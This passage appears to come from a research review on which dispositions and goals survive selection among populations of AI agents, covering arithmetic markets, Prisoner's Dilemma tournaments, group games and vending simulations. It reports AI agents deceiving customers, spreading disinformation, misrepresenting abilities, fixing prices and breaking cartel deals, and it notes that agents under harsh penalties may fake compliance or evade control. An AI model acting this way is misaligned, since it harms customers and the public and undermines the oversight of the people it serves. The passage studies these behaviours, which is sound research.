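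Lo and Zhao find several ways this protection could end. AI agents may learn to recover without people. They may also become too numerous for people to restore more than a small share of them. Restoring 1,000 agents covers half of a population of 2,000 but only 0.1% of a million. People may also stop checking which agents were helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they check. Agents face the same free-rider problem when they punish rule-breakers.

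### Endowments and limits on competition

An agent with a fixed endowment doesn't need continuing support. If its resources earn 5% a year and it spends only the return, it can pursue its goal indefinitely. But if the economy also grows by 5% a year, the agent's share of it halves about every 14 years. The agent can also buy less each year if the price of electricity or computing power rises with the economy, and it loses everything if someone takes the endowment or the legal owner redirects it.

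An authority could protect many unusual goals at once, for instance by reserving 2% of all computing power for them. Everyone else would have to give up that 2%, and somebody would have to enforce the rule. Limits on growth also put the protected area at a disadvantage unless they apply everywhere. If the protected area starts with half of the world's resources and grows at 3% a year while the rest grows at 5%, its share falls to about 13% after a century.

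Lo and Zhao find that restricting which AI systems people may deploy can make helpful behavior common, but that it gradually disappears once the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it. Stricter penalties don't necessarily help. When evaluators make mistakes, strong penalties can leave agents better off appearing compliant or evading control than changing their behavior.

### Goals that resist change

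Besides correcting copying errors, an agent can protect its goal by ruling out certain actions regardless of what it learns. This prevents the goal from changing but doesn't stop other types of agent from growing faster.

Brennan and colleagues calculate that an absolute prohibition survives any amount of task-only training, but that a lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average if people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time. A very strong prior belief, equivalent to 10,000 past observations, is less risky because experience can still change it. After 100 further experiences that confirm the rule, it takes about 10,100 rounds of task-only training before half of the copies break it. At the same 5% reward rate, a lineage with this prior initially grows about 23% more slowly than one with the ideal split, and about 7% more slowly after 1,000 encounters.

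An agent that never changes its mind can influence others too, like the committed agents in the naming game. But if ordinary agents also resist changes to their goals, they produce fewer agents with unusual goals by mistake. In a population of a million, a goal with a 5% handicap would settle at 20 agents instead of 20,000 if the error rate were one per million copies instead of one per thousand.

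## Experiments on which dispositions win in populations of AI agents

If the model that copies an agent's instructions tends to make errors in one direction, a goal can spread or disappear even if it has no effect on the agent's success. An experiment on selection therefore needs a comparison group in which success doesn't affect which agents get copied. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a group.

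### Copying the agents that make money

Each population has 20 agents that run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and do arithmetic with five-digit numbers. The agents differ only in their system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before each task. Every agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for each answer. When an agent runs out of money, it disappears, and the model writes a new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learn how the market pays them or whether their answers were right.

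In one market, an agent pays a 500-unit fine for each wrong answer, so it has to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers carry no fine, but an agent pays one unit for each token (roughly a piece of a word) it writes, so it breaks even at 100 tokens. The comparison group has no money, and the researchers replace two randomly chosen agents per round. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

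| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points with fines and by 29 points without selection. The 29-point rise isn't statistically significant, but if it is real, about half of the improvement under fines may have come from the model's tendency to write more elaborate prompts.

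Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market didn't reward wrong answers. Agents that work through a problem step by step use more tokens and are right more often, so selection against token use also reduced accuracy. By the end, prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator." An unusual goal could disappear in the same way if the agents that hold it also behave in ways that selection penalizes, even if the goal itself uses no resources.

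A goal could also spread by luck. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, the whole final population descended from one founder. If that founder's prompt had contained an odd but harmless instruction, every agent might have inherited it.

Vallinder and Hughes studied selection among language models without such a comparison group in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents play a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The donor sees information about the recipient's reputation. After each generation, the better-performing half survive, and new agents write their strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues report that over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o.

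These differences could come from selection or from the way each model writes new strategies. All the agents also have the same goal, to end up with as many resources as possible, and they know only the best half will survive. The experiment therefore tests which strategies spread among self-interested agents, but gives little evidence about what happens when their goals differ.

### Aggressive and cooperative strategies

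In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Each model writes 25 strategies per attitude and turns them into computer code. A match lasts 1,000 rounds. In each round, both agents get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets none. A Moran process then runs on a population of 12 agents until one attitude takes over. The table gives the percentage of runs that aggressive agents won when the model wrote its strategies from a plain description of the game. In the columns with errors, each move has a 10% chance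 of being flipped.

| Model that wrote the strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
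| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

The payoffs explain most of this. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies and no errors, two aggressors average 1.00 points each per round, an aggressor and a cooperator average 1.89 each, and two cooperators average 2.98 each. Cooperators earn more whichever type is common, so in a large population the aggressors would disappear whatever their starting share. In a population of 12, aggressors still win occasionally by luck.

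The starting mix matters more when Gemini 2.5 Flash writes its strategies for a real-world scenario, such as a trade negotiation, with no mention of game theory. Its aggressors then earn 1.29 against each other and 1.80 against cooperators, while cooperators earn 0.99 against aggressors and 2.57 against each other. With neutral agents left out, the threshold formula gives 72%. In a large population, aggressors should take over if they start above that share and disappear if they start below it. Aggressors won 24% of runs when they started as a third of the population and 65% when they started as two thirds.

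Errors help the aggressors by disrupting cooperation. Suppose cooperators copy whatever their partner did last. Two of them earn 3 points each per round without errors but average only 2.25 with them, because each mistake sets off a series of retaliations. Errors raise the average for two agents that always try to defect from 1 to 1.29, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake.

More careful reasoning also helps aggressors. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its own strategies, aggressors won 23% of the runs that began with equal numbers, up from 2%, and 59% of the runs that began with eight aggressors, up from 12%. The rewritten aggressors still earned less than cooperators on average, but the gap was much smaller, so more of the runs were decided by luck. Capable agents may therefore face weaker selection against aggression than these cooperative results suggest.

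A match of 1,000 rounds also gives cooperators plenty of time to discover an aggressor and retaliate, so hiding an aggressive attitude is of little use if the first few moves reveal it. If a match with the same payoffs could end after any round, an agent facing a partner that never forgives a defection would gain by cooperating only if the chance of another round were at least 50%.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments played by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied how likely matches were to end, assigned the models no attitudes, and collected 32,000 written explanations of their moves. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Payne and Alloui-Cros found Google's Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar's own results fit that pattern, but the two Gemini models sometimes differ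 more from each other than from other companies' models. Each model also writes the code for its own strategies, so differences in programming skill may explain some of the variation.

### Why selfish assistants do better in large groups

Retaliation is harder when many agents interact at once. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users tell their assistants to be either selfish or collective-minded. The assistants see only how many others cooperated in the last round, so they can't avoid or punish a particular agent.

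The assistants run on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and play one of three games for 20 rounds at a time:

- **Public goods:** the game doubles whatever agents contribute and divides it equally among everyone.
- **Collective risk:** everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the agents contribute.
- **Common resource:** agents harvest from a stock that grows back only if enough of them hold back.

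After each generation, every user compares results with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if the two did equally well, and at most 73% if the other user did better. The table gives averages from the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total payoff and 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective-minded, groups of 4 | Collective-minded, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
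|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish assistants dominate in groups of 64 even though everyone would be better off if most were collective-minded. The researchers think small groups help collective-minded assistants because some groups contain only that type by chance (a form of assortment), and the assistants in them do very well and attract imitators.

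In the public goods game, the payoffs are another cause. An agent in a group of four gets back half of each unit it contributes, so each unit lowers its payoff by 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back only a thirty-second, so each unit lowers its payoff by about 0.97. Researchers could separate this effect from the effect of group size by raising the multiplier to 32 in the large groups, so that each contributor again gets back half.

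Selfish instructions didn't always make assistants harmful. In the common resource game with groups of four, Gemini assistants with selfish instructions made up 41% of the population, but welfare was still 91%. Gemini's strategies kept the shared stock healthy in such small groups whatever the mix of attitudes.

### When agents choose their partners

The cooperators in these large groups might have done better if they could have avoided the selfish agents. Earlier experiments had found that partner choice can produce cooperation even among purely selfish learners, because defectors get fewer partners. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested partner choice on agents with different goals.

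Each population has 16 agents that learn by trial and error over 30,000 episodes. In every episode, each agent sees everyone's last move, picks a partner and plays one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers set each agent's goal by choosing what its learning algorithm rewards. A selfish agent's reward is its points in the game. Others get rewards for a high or low joint total, for equal or unequal payoffs, or for cooperating or defecting. A norm follower gets a penalty if it defects against an agent that cooperated last time. In each population, eight agents share one of nine goals, and the other eight each have a different one of the remaining goals.

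Partner choice didn't protect the norm followers. They learned to choose partners that usually defect, because with such partners they could hardly ever break their rule against cheating cooperators. The defectors exploited them, and the norm followers earned the fewest points of all the types, though they often did very well by their own standard. The result shows that such a rule isn't enough to drive out exploiters unless it gives agents a reason to avoid them.

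Agents with generous goals earned fewer points than selfish or hostile ones. In a selfish majority, selfish agents often defected but weren't unpopular as partners. But the number of agents of each type stays fixed, because no agent copies the successful ones. If agents did, the norm followers would presumably decline first.

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) includes reproduction in its simulations of 100 agents over 1,000 iterations. When the agents couldn't learn, the most self-sacrificing ones disappeared because they were more likely to die before they could reproduce.

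*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives one reason the starting mix of agents matters for partner choice. It proves that partner choice can encourage cooperation among learning agents only if they differ enough in how they behave. If every agent cooperates equally often, an agent gains nothing by changing partners, so cooperating more doesn't attract partners. A few unusually cooperative agents might therefore help a population start cooperating. In the long run, agents in the model mostly end up almost always cooperating or almost always defecting.

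### When agents can't see who is selfish

Hiding the agents' goals apparently didn't help the selfish ones in the hunting society of *Why Are We Moral*, though it should have if observability is what protects cooperators. The researchers use prompts to create two agents of each of four types, and offspring inherit their parent's type. All the agents run on GPT-5-mini. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had members after 80 steps.

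| Setting | Runs | Helps everyone | Helps those who help others | Helps only family | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Agents that helped everyone survived in all four runs with hidden types. The researchers think this happened because nobody could mistake these agents for selfish ones, whereas agents that helped selectively sometimes misjudged potential partners and refused to work with them.

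The extinction of selfish agents in all four runs is weak evidence that hidden selfishness fails. If selfish agents had a 25% chance of surviving each run, whether or not others could see their type, they would die out in all four runs 32% of the time. They also revealed themselves by openly attacking and robbing others. Agents that helped only their family were better at passing for cooperators, because others took a while to notice whom they helped. These agents survived in two of the four runs.

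Even if no other agent had ever excluded them, the selfish agents would probably have left fewer surviving descendants than the rest. The researchers defined selfish agents as having offspring but not caring for them, and newborn agents are so weak that they usually need food from a parent.

### Competing for customers and voters

Buyers and voters who can't check an agent's claims may favor a dishonest agent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win the approval of simulated audiences in three kinds of contest. They measured how the training changed the models' success and behavior.

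| Contest | Change in success | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

The behavior changed even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. These changes are relative, so the near tripling of disinformation may have started from a low level. But they came from training, not just a prompt, which makes them better evidence about what developers might unintentionally select for.

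The figures don't establish that the models succeeded because they were deceptive. As in the arithmetic market, training for one trait may have changed another that was correlated with it. Researchers could test this by training models for sales while penalizing false claims. If most of the extra sales remained, honest models could compete, and developers would only need to screen out deception.

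*Evolving Deception* (2026), by Ying and colleagues, links deception to success more directly. In 50 scenarios, two agents with private information about their abilities bid for a client's contract, then reflect on the result and rewrite their own instructions. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. The experiment doesn't copy or remove agents, so an honest agent would learn to deceive rather than be eliminated by selection.

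### Vending machines in competition

Simulated businesses give agents more ways to cheat and more time to do it. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Andon Labs, which created the test, also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models compete at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Each model's score depends only on its final bank balance.

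In a round on July 24, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The agents knew that their competitors were AIs but not which models. According to a report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14.

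All three agents paid $1.50 a bottle for the drinks. If each sold 100 bottles at the agreed price, each would make $65. An agent that undercut the others by a cent and took all 300 sales would make $192, until the others reacted. The Arena therefore rewards an agent for joining an agreement and then breaking it, at least once.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) ranks Opus 5 first with $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to the test in which Opus 5 ran its business alone.

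Results from other rounds are mixed on whether misconduct improves performance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier models and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behavior, but also performed worse. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who has an obvious interest as OpenAI's chief executive, claimed GPT-5.5 won honestly against a rival that lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

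These models differ in skill as well as honesty, so comparing their balances can't isolate the effect of either. A better comparison would enter the same model several times with different instructions about honesty. The Arena also doesn't copy its winners, so its results would create selection pressure only if developers trained models to do well in it or customers chose models by their scores.

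### Goals that are merely odd

Nearly all of these experiments compare selfish agents with generous ones, or honest agents with deceptive ones. None includes an agent that behaves normally toward others but spends its profits on an unusual goal, such as canals. The closest are the agents that Tennant and colleagues rewarded for equal payoffs, regardless of how much anyone earned. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give equal payoffs, so these agents never learned to cooperate fully. Yet when the population included eight of them, the one selfish agent learned to cooperate about 40% of the time, more than in any other population. An unusual goal can therefore change how other agents behave even if it is neither generous nor hostile.

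Researchers could use the arithmetic markets to test a goal unrelated to other agents. Suppose that half of the first prompts also told the agent to write a sentence about canals, which would take about 20 tokens. In the market with fines, the sentence would incur no charge, so selection should neither favor nor disfavor the instruction. In the market with token charges, an agent that used 160 tokens without the sentence would last about 17 rounds, and one that used 180 with it would last about 12. The comparison group would show whether the model tended to drop the instruction when it rewrote prompts.

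Most existing designs are too small to detect a weaker handicap. The comparison group replaces two of its 20 agents per round, so it turns over only two and a half times in 25 rounds. At that pace, a goal that lowered growth by 1% would on average fall from 50% of the population to about 49.4%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In a Moran process with 12 agents, a newcomer with a 1% handicap takes over 7.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for one with no handicap. Making that difference twice as large as its standard error would take about 15,000 runs, and Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 per condition. Such runs take little compute when the strategies are computer code, but not when every move requires an answer from a language model.

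The result also depends on how researchers install a disposition. Models interpret the same instruction very differently. When aggressive strategies met each other, those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 41% of the time, and those written by GPT-5.4 Mini less than 1%. An agent prompted to be selfish tends to act selfishly in the open, as in the hunting society, while one that acquired a selfish goal in training might behave well until it no longer needed partners.

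A goal given in a prompt is easier to lose than a trained one, because whoever copies the agent can rewrite the prompt. Researchers could test whether prompted and trained goals survive equally well by fine-tuning some copies of a model to pursue a goal, giving other copies the same goal in a prompt, and letting both groups compete in one market.
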